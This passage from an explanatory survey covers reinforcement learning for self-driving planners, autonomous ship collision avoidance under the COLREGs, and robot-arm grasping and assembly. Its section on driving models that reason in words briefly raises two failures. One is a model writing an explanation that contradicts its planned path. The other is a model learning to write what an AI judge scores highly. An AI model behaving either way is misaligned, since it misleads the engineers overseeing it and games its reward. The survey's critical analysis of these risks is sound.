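| 8 RL steps per imitation step | 0.125 | 0.323 | 5.29 |

These ratios correspond to about 77 collisions with imitation only, 48 with RL only and 30 with the best mixture. Continuing imitation alongside RL therefore made the car safer as well as more human-like. However, the ride became less smooth, as measured by jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes.

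RAD's headline claim is a collision rate three times lower than that of imitation-based methods. That figure compares RAD with VADv2, a separate planner that collided in 27 per cent of scenes. RAD's collision rate was 2.6 times lower than that of its own imitation-only version, which is a fairer measure of what the final training stage contributed.

PPO also needed auxiliary objectives, which Gao and colleagues added to push the policy toward the right correction when it makes an error. If the car hits something ahead, for instance, these objectives raise the probability of braking. With PPO but without the objectives, the collision ratio was 0.249, slightly worse than with imitation only. With the objectives but without PPO it was 0.187, and with both it was 0.089. Much of the gain thus depended on engineers' knowledge of how to avoid a crash, which the policy had not learned by trial and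 error alone in the training available.

In RAD, as in Waymo's early test, the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their reconstructions are weak at showing pedestrians, poorly lit scenes and places the original cameras did not see.

### Using RL to choose between plans

RL is hard to apply to a planner that outputs a path several seconds long. The path consists of dozens of numbers, but the reward is a single score, which gives little indication of which part of the path was at fault. *RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two networks. A generator, which first learns from about 50,000 hours of human driving, proposes several paths. A discriminator scores them, and RL trains the discriminator to give higher scores to paths that turn out well.

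The training method is a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers originally developed for language models. GRPO doesn't need a value function to judge an action. It makes several attempts from the same starting point and compares their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the car makes four attempts at a junction, and one earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all four earn the same reward, the rewards don't show which attempt was better, so RAD-2 discards scenes in which they vary too little. During training, RAD-2 also makes the car keep to a chosen path for a short time, so that the result reflects that choice rather than a rapid series of different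 ones.

RAD-2 saves computation by shifting the network's internal bird's-eye view of the recorded scene to match the car's new position, instead of generating new camera images. In this simulator, on 512 scenes selected for their danger, RAD-2 had a collision rate of 23.4 per cent, compared with 53.3 per cent for ResAD, an imitation-trained planner that generates paths in the same way. The rate of at-fault collisions was 9.2 per cent for RAD-2 and 26.4 per cent for ResAD.

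On a photorealistic benchmark of 256 scenes, the differences between the best methods were much smaller. RAD-2 collided in 25.0 per cent of scenes, the original RAD in 28.1 per cent, and a rival method, Senna-2, in 26.9 per cent. RAD-2 therefore had eight fewer collisions than RAD and five fewer than Senna-2. Counting only the collisions that each method caused, RAD-2 and Senna-2 had almost identical rates.

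Gao and colleagues also tested RAD-2 in a real car in city traffic, and report smoother driving and better "perceived safety". The test shows that the system can run outside a simulator, but how safe a ride feels is weak evidence of how often the car would crash.

### Driving models that reason in words

Researchers have also started to apply RL to vision-language-action models. These are usually large networks trained first on images and text, then trained further to output a driving path. Some generate written reasoning before the path, because their developers hope general knowledge will help in situations that are rare in driving data.

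Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such model. The model uses images from several cameras and the car's recent motion to write a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and to plan about six seconds of driving. It first learns to output paths, then learns to explain its decisions from examples that link each decision to something visible in the scene, such as a stopped car ahead. People wrote some of these explanations, and AI models, including GPT-5, wrote many more.

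RL comes last and rewards three things:

- The quality of the reasoning, as judged by a large reasoning model.
- The agreement between the reasoning and the planned path.
- The quality of the path itself.

The reward for agreement between explanation and path addresses a problem specific to these models. A model that has learned to imitate explanations could write "slow down for the cyclist" and then plan a path that speeds up. The explanation and the path might each look plausible alone, but an engineer who read the explanation would be misled about what the car was about to do.

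In closed-loop simulation, the complete Alpamayo-R1 model left the road 35 per cent less often than a version that only planned paths, and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. These gains reflect the reasoning data as well as RL. RL alone improved the quality of the model's reasoning by 45 per cent and the reasoning's agreement with the car's actions by 37 per cent. However, a large reasoning model scored the quality of the reasoning, and a model of this kind had also supplied the reward. The 45 per cent gain may therefore partly show that Alpamayo-R1 learned to write what such a model scores highly.

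Nvidia also tested the model on a real car in city traffic, where it took 99 milliseconds to produce a plan. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 1.4 metres in that time. The test showed that a model that reasons in words can run fast enough to drive, but a successful drive gives little information about the rare failures that the reasoning was added to address.

Reasoning takes time, so some models learn to do it selectively. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, AutoVLA can reason first or act directly, and AdaThinkDrive uses RL to learn when reasoning is worth the delay.

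GRPO is common in this work. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) applies it to driving, to answering questions about the drive, and to writing notes that help other models understand the scene. *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses it with several rewards, including one for formatting each part of the answer correctly and one for how closely the chosen manoeuvre matches the correct one in the dataset.

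Rewarding a model for matching the dataset is RL in a much weaker sense than RAD's. If the human driver in the dataset braked, a model that changes lane loses reward even if changing lane would have been safer. Only a reward based on what happens after the manoeuvre can teach the model to choose better than the human driver did.

### What refinement can damage

Adjusting a network to fix its behaviour in one situation can change its behaviour in others. Guan and Li (2026) measured this on 1,708 nuPlan scenes in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*. Their original planner collided or left the road in 244 of the scenes. They then retrained the whole network with conventional RL on scenes where the planner had driven unsafely, and compared the result with their own method, which leaves the original network unchanged.

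| Planner | Unsafe scenes repaired | Safe scenes still safe | Total unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 1,464 of 1,464 | 244 |
| Retrained with RL | 111 of 244 | 871 of 1,464 | 726 |
| Recoverability policy editing | 117 of 244 | 1,451 of 1,464 | 140 |

Retraining the planner with RL fixed 45.5 per cent of its original failures but caused so many new ones that the total tripled. Someone who tested the retrained planner only on the original failures would have thought it was much safer.

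RL refinement may not always do such damage. The retraining used only scenes that the planner had failed, whereas RAD kept training on ordinary human driving as well. Lu and colleagues also found better results with broader training. Their combined policy failed in 3.61 per cent of the hardest scenes when it trained only on the hardest 1 per cent, compared with 2.59 per cent when it trained on the hardest 10 per cent. These results suggest that a planner needs to keep training on scenes it can already handle.

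Guan and Li's alternative adds a small correction to the original planner's path only when necessary. One network estimates whether the planner will stay safe without correction. A second estimates whether the car can still return to a situation the planner can handle. If the first estimate is low and the second is high enough, a third network, trained with PPO, adjusts the path until the planner can safely take over again.

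In one scene, a vehicle pulls out from the side as the car approaches a red light. The original planner brakes, and the two vehicles collide. The edited planner intervenes three times, for 2.1 seconds in total, and speeds the car up slightly, so it gets past with 53 centimetres to spare.

Guan and Li prove that their method keeps the car safe from any disturbance it can recover from. The proof assumes that both estimates are exact and that the car's surroundings develop predictably. In practice, neural networks supply the estimates, and 127 of the original 244 failures remained.

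### What companies say about cars on public roads

Waymo's August 2026 blog post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* gives some indication of how RL fits into a commercial service. It says that replaying recorded traffic is insufficient because the other vehicles don't react to what the car does. Lu and colleagues relied on this kind of simulation in 2022. Waymo now describes closed-loop simulation, in which traffic does react, as essential for "unlocking powerful techniques like Reinforcement Learning".

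The post links this work to the Waymo World Model, which the company presented in February 2026. A world model is a network that learns to generate what happens next in a scene, including how the scene would change if the car acted differently. It can simulate dangerous events that a fleet would rarely record, such as a vehicle cutting across three lanes of a freeway. Xu and colleagues caution that this data needs careful calibration to keep road users' behaviour realistic. If simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones, RL may teach the car to pull out in front of people who won't stop.

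In Waymo's cars, a separate onboard AI-based validation layer checks every path the main driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer a "hard backstop" and says it incorporates techniques such as RL. Waymo's post doesn't state the assumptions under which the layer would catch every unsafe path, so it is not known to be a hard constraint like a formally checked filter. A learned checker can also make mistakes, although a separate one is less likely to make the same mistake as the driving system at the same moment.

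Another system, the Waymo Critic, checks for unsafe driving, traffic violations and problems such as uncomfortable braking, on the road and in simulation. This lets engineers concentrate on the most complex cases. Waymo says that without the Critic, the driving system would risk evaluating its own performance. A critic like this could in principle supply rewards for RL, but Waymo describes the Critic's role as detecting and measuring problems.

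Public documents do not show how much of any deployed car's behaviour comes from RL. Waymo lists RL alongside large models trained on driving data, detailed maps, three types of sensor and the validation layer. It does not publish a comparison of its cars with and without RL, so their record on the road cannot be credited to RL in particular.

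## How is reinforcement learning used to steer ships?

Researchers train ship agents with many of the same algorithms they use for driving agents, often PPO, but a ship is much harder to stop or turn than a car. A ship has no brakes, so it has to reverse its propeller, and a large ship may travel more than a kilometre before it stops. When the rudder moves, the hull takes time to turn and slides sideways as it does. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *A novel ship collision avoidance awareness approach for cooperating ships*, describe ships as having large inertia and relatively weak driving forces.

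Wind and current also push a ship off course. If a ship heads north at 5 metres per second (about 10 knots) through a current flowing east at 1 metre per second, it travels 11 degrees east of its heading. After seven minutes it is about 400 metres east of where it would have been without the current. The sea has few marked lanes to show where other vessels will go, and an encounter with another vessel can last many minutes.

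### The rules for avoiding collisions

The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, or COLREGs, date from 1972. For two vessels under engine power that can see each other, they distinguish three kinds of encounter:

- **Head-on:** both vessels turn to starboard (right), so that they pass port side to port side.
- **Crossing:** the vessel that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and avoids crossing ahead of the other if it can.
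- **Overtaking:** the overtaking vessel keeps clear. A vessel is overtaking if it comes up from behind, at more than 112.5 degrees from the direction of the other vessel's bow.

In crossing and overtaking encounters, one vessel, called the give-way vessel, must take early and substantial action to keep clear of the other. The other, called the stand-on vessel, must hold its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can predict its movements. The stand-on vessel may manoeuvre if the give-way vessel is clearly failing to give way, and must do so once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone.

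Suppose two ships are on courses that cross at right angles, each 2 kilometres from the crossing point and moving at 5 metres per second. They will collide in 400 seconds. If the give-way ship turns 20 degrees to starboard immediately, it passes behind the other at a distance of about 490 metres. If it waits until 100 seconds before the collision, the same turn leaves only about 120 metres, and less in practice because the ship cannot turn instantly.

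The COLREGs also call for a change of course large enough for the other crew to notice, rather than a series of small changes. An RL agent that adjusts its heading slightly every second could therefore keep a safe distance and still break the rules.

The COLREGs become harder to apply when several ships meet. A ship with one vessel crossing from starboard and another from port may have to give way to the first while holding its course for the second. Zhao, Li and Zhang, who studied ferry manoeuvres in busy waters like the Dover Strait, note that the rules can be ambiguous in such close encounters. Avoiding a collision then depends heavily on the crew's seamanship and experience, which are hard to express as a reward.

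### What a ship agent observes and controls

A typical ship agent receives the ship's speed and turning rate, its position relative to a planned path, and the positions and velocities of nearby vessels. On a real ship, data on other vessels would come from radar and the automatic identification system (AIS), through which ships broadcast their position, course and speed. The agent sets the rudder and engine, or chooses a heading and leaves the rudder to an autopilot. Its reward usually depends on making progress, staying near the path, keeping a distance from obstacles and following the COLREGs.

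In *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer, Rasheed and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train one such agent in a simulation of CyberShip II, a model supply ship 1.255 metres long. The agent controls the ship's forward thrust and turning force, and the simulated sea has no wind, waves or current.

The simulated ship has 180 distance sensors with a range of 1.5 kilometres. Training stalled when the network received all 180 readings, so Meyer and colleagues grouped the sensors into nine sectors, with the narrowest at the front. For each sector, the agent receives one number for how far the ship could travel before the gaps between obstacles became too narrow, and two for the velocity of the nearest moving vessel. Six more numbers describe the ship's own motion and its position relative to the path, so the agent receives 33 in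 all. The simulator provides the other vessels' exact velocities, but a real ship would have to estimate them.

The discount factor is 0.999 per decision. If the agent made one decision a second, a collision 400 seconds away would keep 67 per cent of its weight in the return. With a factor of 0.99 it would keep only 2 per cent, so the agent would have little reason to act early.

### How the reward represents the rules

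The agent earns reward for moving along its path and for staying close to it. Meyer and colleagues multiply these two quantities together, because an agent rewarded only for being close could sail to the path and stop there. A collision costs 10,000 points. The agent also loses points for approaching land or another vessel, and the COLREGs enter through the penalty for other vessels. For a vessel detected by one sensor, this penalty is

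$$r_{\text{vessel}} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma|\theta|}}\;\alpha\,e^{(\zeta_v v-\zeta_x)x}$$

Here $x$ is the distance to the other vessel in metres, $\theta$ is its angle from the bow, and $v$ is its speed towards the ship. The fraction gives more weight to vessels ahead than to vessels behind. With $\gamma$ at 1 and the angle in radians, the fraction is 0.5 for a vessel straight ahead and 0.17 for one directly to the side. The constant $\alpha$, set at 75, scales the penalty.

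The values of $\zeta_x$ and $\zeta_v$ depend on whether the other vessel is to starboard, to port or astern. The distance setting $\zeta_x$ is 0.007 to starboard and 0.009 to port, so the penalty shrinks more slowly with distance on the starboard side. If the other vessel is neither approaching nor moving away, the agent's penalty is larger for a vessel to starboard than for one equally far away to port. This encourages the agent to pass with other vessels on its port side, as the rule for head-on encounters requires.

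The speed setting $\zeta_v$ complicates this. The published settings give the following penalties for a vessel 300 metres away, before the weighting for angle:

| Motion of the other vessel | Penalty, to starboard | Penalty, to port |
|---|---|---|
| Moving away at 0.5 m/s | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Neither approaching nor moving away | 9.2 | 5.0 |
| Approaching at 0.5 m/s | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| Approaching at 1 m/s | 30.5 | 41.2 |

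In the last row, the penalty is larger for the vessel to port, which seems to contradict the formula's purpose. Meyer and colleagues deliberately gave speed less weight on the starboard side because the agent otherwise reacted too strongly to vessels there. The formula gives a stranger result if a vessel to port approaches at more than about 1.3 metres per second. The exponent then becomes positive, so the penalty increases with the vessel's distance.

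The complete reward, except after a collision, is

$$r = \lambda\,r_{\text{path}} + r_{\text{land}} + r_{\text{vessels}} + r_{\text{time}}$$

The last term is a small penalty for taking longer. The weight $\lambda$ reduces the reward for following the path when another vessel is near. For a vessel 200 metres away, $\lambda$ is about 0.03 if it is approaching and about 0.27 if it is moving away. The agent can therefore earn more reward for following its path after passing behind another vessel than while crossing ahead of one.

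None of these terms directly expresses a rule such as "turn to starboard". Meyer and colleagues chose the constants by intuition and adjusted them after watching the agent in tests. Someone reading the reward would struggle to predict which rules the trained agent would follow.

The reward also leaves out the stand-on vessel's duty to hold its course. Meyer and colleagues treat their ship as the give-way vessel in every encounter because it is much smaller than the others. They cite the rule that vessels must keep clear of any vessel restricted in its ability to manoeuvre. But the COLREGs reserve this status for vessels restricted by the nature of their work, such as dredgers and cable layers, so being large is not enough. Always giving way can be dangerous if the other crew is also manoeuvring and expects the ship to hold its course.

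### What the simulated agents achieved

In simple tests, Meyer and colleagues' agent reliably turned to starboard when another vessel approached within 5 degrees of head-on. It usually passed behind crossing vessels, but it crossed ahead of those approaching from more than 45 degrees off the bow, with what the researchers considered a good margin.

Meyer and colleagues then tested the agent in a reconstruction of the Trondheim Fjord in Norway, with other vessels following tracks recorded through AIS. The agent steered through Froan, an area with hundreds of small islands, but when it met another vessel in a narrow passage there, it got lost looking for another route. In training, every fixed obstacle had been a circle that the ship could sail around. Meyer and colleagues show these results as plots of the ship's track and don't give a success rate.

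The Trondheim group published success rates in a 2022 follow-up, which replaced the earlier penalty with an index of collision risk. The index is based mainly on how close the two vessels will come if neither changes course, how soon that will happen, and how far apart they are now. It also depends on the other vessel's direction and whether it is moving towards the ship. In tests of 100 episodes, the new agent followed the rules in every head-on encounter and every crossing from either side. Even if each type of encounter was tested in 100 separate runs, an agent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent could still record no failures. The starting angles varied by only 5 degrees either way, and the researchers did not measure compliance in the reconstructed fjord.

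Zhao and Roh (2019), in *COLREGs-Compliant Multiship Collision Avoidance Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied congested waters where each ship must keep making decisions to avoid several others. Chun, Roh and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Collision Avoidance for an Autonomous Ship*, assess the risk from each nearby vessel and have the agent set the rudder to avoid the most dangerous one. They measure risk using a ship domain, an area around the ship that other vessels should stay out of, shaped to reflect the COLREGs and the ship's ability to manoeuvre. They report that the agent handled complex and unexpected changes better than A*, a standard path-search method. But avoiding the most dangerous vessel could bring the ship closer to the second most dangerous.

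That agent controlled only the rudder. The group later added speed control, so a ship without room to turn can change speed to let another ship pass. *Method for collision avoidance based on deep reinforcement learning with path-speed control* (Chun, Roh and colleagues, 2024) tested this version on the Imazu problem, a standard set of encounters with one to three other ships.

### Why the results are hard to compare

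Most groups build their own simulator. Meyer and colleagues' agent receives distances and exact velocities on a calm sea. The simulator in *Aeolus Ocean* (Vekinis, 2023) instead draws a realistic ocean and uses computer vision to detect other vessels. An agent could do worse there because it failed to recognise a ship, even if it would have made the right decision had it seen the ship.

The groups also turn the rules into rewards in different ways, and success can mean reaching a destination, avoiding a collision or making the manoeuvre that the rules require. An agent that crosses ahead of another vessel with a wide margin avoids a collision and reaches its destination, but it might not have made the required manoeuvre. The Imazu problem standardises the starting positions, but groups using it can still simulate different ships and score them differently.

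The behaviour of the other vessels in training also matters. *COLREGs-compliant ship collision avoidance strategy based on proximal policy optimization algorithm* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains several ships together in a cooperative framework, so the other ships can react, unlike recorded tracks. But a policy trained this way could come to rely on its partners' cooperation, just as self-play drivers may rely on one another's habits. A high score among cooperating ships would then be weak evidence of how the policy would handle a human crew that behaves differently.

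### Confined waters and currents

Recent work addresses waters closer to the coast, where Meyer and colleagues' agent had trouble. *An Improved Method for Ship Collision Avoidance Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, 2026) covers ports and coastal waters, where many ships' routes overlap. In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for such waters and then tested it on a real vessel.

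The simulator can move 65,536 vessels through 50 commands in 0.028 seconds on one GPU. The two training maps are 2 kilometres square, with three fixed and three moving obstacles. One map has a coastline and fish farms, and the other has a port with a narrow entrance between breakwaters. The moving obstacles follow set routes at constant speed and do not react to the ship.

The agent uses PPO to choose one of 18 headings. It receives a map-like image of its surroundings and a short history of its own observations. It needs the history to detect currents, which a single observation can't show. For example, a ship that keeps ending up east of where it steered is probably in a current. The current's direction and strength change between training episodes, so the agent learns to correct for different currents.

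Before the agent chooses a heading, a program removes those that seem likely to cause a collision soon. It uses velocity obstacles, a method that finds the velocities that would lead to a collision if the other vessel kept its course and speed. It also removes headings that would take the ship into or too near the coast. Cui and colleagues report that this filtering roughly halves the training needed.

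They compared their agent with two RL agents that have the same kind of safety information built into the reward, and with a controller that uses velocity obstacles alone:

| Method | Success, coastline | Success, port |
|---|---|---|
| Sim2Sea | 93% | 90% |
| RL with a COLREGs reward | 83% | 77% |
| RL with a velocity-obstacle reward | 77% | 47% |
| Velocity obstacles, no RL | 70% | 67% |

The RL agents' success percentages are consistent with 30 runs per map. If so, Sim2Sea succeeded only three more times than the COLREGs agent on the coastline map and four more times in the port, and chance could explain much of these differences. In the port, the agent with a velocity-obstacle reward did worse than the simple controller based on the same idea, so adding RL does not automatically improve a classical method.

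Success in this table means reaching the destination without a collision, so an agent could score well even if it passed every vessel on the wrong side. Cui and colleagues do not report how often any of the agents followed the COLREGs, and the reward they describe for Sim2Sea has no term for following them.

The check on headings also covers only the next few decisions, with five given as an example. At one decision a second and 10 knots, the ship travels only about 26 metres in five decisions. The check may prevent some last-moment mistakes, but the COLREGs require action much earlier. It also assumes that the ship moves in a straight line at its chosen heading, so it offers no guarantee, unlike the formally checked agent of Krasowski and Althoff.

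### Trials on real vessels

Researchers have tested a few RL agents on the water, mostly with small craft. *Automatic collision avoidance of multiple ships based on deep Q-learning* (2019) reports experiments with three self-propelled model ships as well as simulations. Tests with model ships involve real water resistance and control delays at little risk, but the models respond much faster than large ships. Cui and colleagues list earlier cases where agents were transferred from simulation to a small surface vessel, a spherical robot in a tank and a wind-powered boat in a basin.

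In their own trial, Cui and colleagues used a 17-ton vessel with two water jets and a top speed of 32 knots. The agent chose a heading once a second while the speed stayed fixed at 10 knots, and a conventional controller worked the throttle and steering. They did not retrain the agent after simulation. A qualified operator stayed on board and could take over at any time.

The agent reached its destinations smoothly and without collisions. Two altered versions did worse on the same vessel. One, trained without random currents and other disturbances, kept swerving from side to side. The other, which had no history of observations, steered erratically and collided, presumably with one of the virtual obstacles described below. The check on headings did not prevent the collision because the vessel's real motion was more complicated than the check assumed.

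The trial shows that an RL policy trained only in simulation can control a vessel of this size in real currents. It is weaker evidence about avoiding collisions, because the vessel was in open water and its computer placed virtual coastlines and fixed obstacles around it. The system also accounted for real vessels detected through AIS, but Cui and colleagues do not say how many came close enough to require a manoeuvre. They show individual tracks but give no success rate for repeated trials.

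Cui and colleagues believe their trial is the first of its kind to succeed on a vessel of this size. A container ship can weigh thousands of times as much and takes far longer to turn. No commercial autonomous ship is publicly known to steer using an RL policy, and one that did would raise further questions about approval under the international code for autonomous ships.

### Comparison with model predictive control

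Model predictive control has a stronger record at sea than reinforcement learning, including the experiments with two other vessels that Krasowski and Althoff cite. In one common version, the controller simulates possible manoeuvres, such as turning 15, 30 or 45 degrees to either side at full or reduced speed. It predicts where the other vessels will go, usually by assuming that they hold their course, and penalises each manoeuvre for collision risk, breaking the COLREGs and leaving the route. The ship starts the manoeuvre with the lowest penalty, and the controller repeats the calculation when new radar data arrive.

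An engineer can inspect the predicted path and penalty for every option. The controller can still break a rule, because it often weighs a breach as one penalty among others. It also needs a good model of the ship, and the amount of calculation grows with the number of vessels and possible manoeuvres.

An RL policy avoids most of that calculation during use, but fast computation matters less at sea than on the road. In the crossing example, a controller that took a second to choose a manoeuvre would use up only 5 metres of the 2 kilometres available. RL may be more useful in crowded waters, where other vessels react to the ship and predictions that they will hold their course are often wrong. To learn to handle those reactions, an agent needs realistic ones in training, but the moving obstacles in Cui and colleagues' simulator don't react at all.

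The comparisons with classical methods do not show which approach is better. Chun and colleagues compared their 2021 agent with A*, and Cui and colleagues compared theirs with a velocity-obstacle controller that does not account for how slowly a ship responds. Model predictive control can account for this, so it would be much harder to outperform.

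## What has reinforcement learning achieved with robot arms?

Agents that drive cars or steer ships do nearly all of their trial and error in simulators. Robot arms are the main exception because researchers have let them learn on real hardware, and the best now succeed at some assembly tasks almost every time.

Robot arms suit reinforcement learning because they can fail thousands of times with little damage or delay. An arm stands on a fixed base and reaches only a metre or so, so researchers can fence off the area around it. It can also move slowly while it learns. If it drops a block, the block usually lands back in the bin, and the next attempt can start within seconds.

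### Learning to grasp from real attempts

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) taught seven arms to pick objects out of bins. The agent receives one camera image, the gripper's height and whether the gripper is open. It chooses how far to move and turn the gripper, whether to open or close it, and when to finish. It earns 1 point if it ends up holding something above a certain height, and loses 0.05 points for each step before the last.

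The system scores its own attempts. After each grasp, the arm lets go over the bin, and a program compares photographs of the bin taken before and after the release. If they differ, the arm must have been holding something. Because nobody had to label the results, the arms could practise unattended at night and at weekends.

QT-Opt uses a neural network to estimate the value of any proposed movement, but there are too many possible movements to compare them all. It therefore draws 64 at random, keeps the six with the highest estimated values, and draws 64 more near those six to find a better one.

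An untrained agent would almost never pick anything up, so Kalashnikov and colleagues started with a simple script that lowered the gripper at a random spot, closed it and lifted. The script worked 15 to 30 per cent of the time. Once the learned policy succeeded in half of its attempts, it replaced the script but still took a random action in one decision out of five.

Varied training data made a large difference. In a simulated version of the task, a policy trained on 300,000 recorded steps from the script alone succeeded 20 per cent of the time. The same number of steps from a half-trained policy gave 37 per cent, and an equal mixture of the two gave 86 per cent. The script's actions were nearly always sensible, so its data contained few examples of what happens when the arm acts differently.

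The full dataset took four months to collect and contains 580,000 grasps from about 800 hours of robot time. A policy trained on these recordings alone picked up unfamiliar objects in 87 per cent of attempts. Further training on 28,000 grasps made with the latest version of the policy raised this to 96 per cent. An earlier method, trained on 900,000 grasps to maximise only the success of the next grasp, succeeded in 78 per cent of attempts. QT-Opt also learned to prepare for a grasp, for example by knocking over a ketchup bottle that was easier to pick up lying down.

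In that test, the arm dropped each object back into the bin, so it could keep choosing easy ones. When it had to empty a bin of 28 objects in 30 attempts, its success rate was 76 per cent, and it emptied the bin in two of five trials. Many of the failures involved small objects in the corners. Some of these were out of reach because Kalashnikov and colleagues had set hard limits on where the gripper could go, to stop it hitting its surroundings.

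*Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (2019) repeats the method on a different robot with different objects, using only recorded data. The arm succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts to empty bins of six objects. This can't be compared directly with the 76 per cent, because there were only 30 attempts and the bin was easier, but it shows that the method works on more than one set of machines.

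### OpenAI's hand and its simulated years

OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation (Irpan, 2019). The hand first learned to turn a block to a required position (OpenAI, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, 2018). A year later, it solved a Rubik's Cube (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019).

No simulator reproduces friction and weight exactly, so a policy trained in a single simulated world may fail on the real hand. Domain randomisation addresses this by changing the simulated physics between episodes. For example, if the simulated cube's weight varies from 60 to 120 grams, the policy has to learn to handle the whole range, which would include a real cube weighing 90 grams.

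Engineers normally choose these ranges by hand. Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice, so that the simulated worlds became more varied and difficult as training went on. Their policy also had a memory and showed signs of using it to adapt to the physics it encountered. The ship agent in *Sim2Sea* similarly needed a history of observations to correct for currents.

According to VentureBeat, the policy had 13,000 years of simulated experience, more than 140,000 times as much as QT-Opt's arms collected. OpenAI reported a success rate of 60 per cent when the cube needed 15 rotations and 20 per cent on the hardest scrambles, which need 26. If each rotation were equally likely to fail, the hand would have failed on only 3 to 6 per cent of rotations, but that would be enough to ruin most attempts at the hardest scrambles.

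Last Week in AI's *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* explains that the RL policy learned only how to make the fingers turn the puzzle's faces, while an existing program chose which faces to turn.

### Learning a task in two hours

QT-Opt took months and OpenAI's hand needed a huge amount of simulation. A method from Berkeley called HIL-SERL usually takes one to two and a half hours on the real robot, because a person helps throughout. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe the steps:

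1. A person steers the arm by remote control to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. These train a classifier to recognise from camera images when the task is complete. The classifier then supplies the reward, which is positive for success and zero otherwise.
2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the whole task.
3. The arm starts to practise. An algorithm similar to SAC draws half of its training data from the demonstrations and half from the arm's own attempts.
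4. The person watches and takes over when the arm gets stuck or heads for trouble, then hands back control. The system stores these corrections with the demonstrations as well as with the arm's own experience. The person intervenes less and less as the policy improves.

Short corrections work best. If the person keeps taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, the agent overestimates the value of the bad positions it had got into, because success followed them. This can make training unstable.

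Luo and colleagues tested each policy 100 times without human help. For most tasks, they compared it with an imitation policy trained with the same number of practice episodes and a similar number of corrections. For the Jenga and pan tasks, where a person can't easily intervene, the imitation policies learned from 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively.

| Task | Training time | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
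|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |

Imitation policies had an average success rate of 49.7 per cent across all tasks. The RL policies were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6, because discounting makes an early success worth more than a late one. Imitation training does not similarly reward a policy for working faster than the person it copies.

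The arm needed human help to learn these tasks. When Luo and colleagues retrained the memory card, dashboard and pan policies without demonstrations or corrections, all three failed every time. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the arm flipped the object in the pan every time, inserted the memory card in 48 per cent of attempts and never fitted the dashboard panel.

A hundred successes in a hundred trials is an excellent result but, as with the ship tests, it is still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 3 per cent. At that rate, an arm inserting a memory card every 4.8 seconds would fail about 22 times an hour. A factory could probably tolerate this, since someone could set the failed parts aside.

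Each policy also does only one job. A script or a person resets the scene between attempts, and in several tasks the arm starts with the part already in its gripper. The policies can recover from some surprises, for example by picking up the dashboard panel again after someone forces the gripper open. But *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) notes that such methods do not explicitly handle visual changes, such as different lighting. HIL-SERL remains a standard baseline, and *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares it with a newer way of using human corrections on five real tasks.

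### Practising laundry, coffee and boxes

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, has applied RL to a much larger model. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) start with a vision-language-action model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. They fine-tune it on demonstrations of one task, have it attempt the task on real arms, and retrain it on the results.

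A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. Every time step gives a reward of -1 and a failure adds a large penalty, so the value of a state during a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. A second network learns to predict this value from the camera images.

Suppose this network predicts that a half-folded shirt needs another 400 steps. If the robot works for 50 steps and the prediction falls to 300, the robot is 50 steps further along than expected, so its actions have an advantage of +50. If the prediction falls only to 380, the advantage is −30. The system marks each action as positive or negative, depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task. It then trains the model to imitate all the actions, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot is in use, the mark is always set to "positive", so the model produces the kind of action that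 went better than expected.

In some attempts, an expert also takes over to correct mistakes, and the system marks every correction as positive. Amin and colleagues use these corrections to fix large errors and the robot's own practice to make finer improvements, such as working faster.

In tests, the model folded laundry, made espresso and assembled cardboard boxes. It succeeded in about 90 per cent or more of attempts at every task except folding varied laundry, which was measured with button-up shirts. On varied laundry and espresso, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations for the task. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight.

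These gains took relatively little practice. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts, with no human corrections, increased successes per hour by 50 per cent. In another test, the robot at first often left a shirt's collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it folded the shirt correctly 97 per cent of the time.

Amin and colleagues also tried PPO on the T-shirt data, and it did much worse. PPO needs the probability of each action, which is hard to compute for the kind of network that generates this model's movements. PPO was also at a disadvantage because it normally learns from fresh attempts and here had to use recordings.

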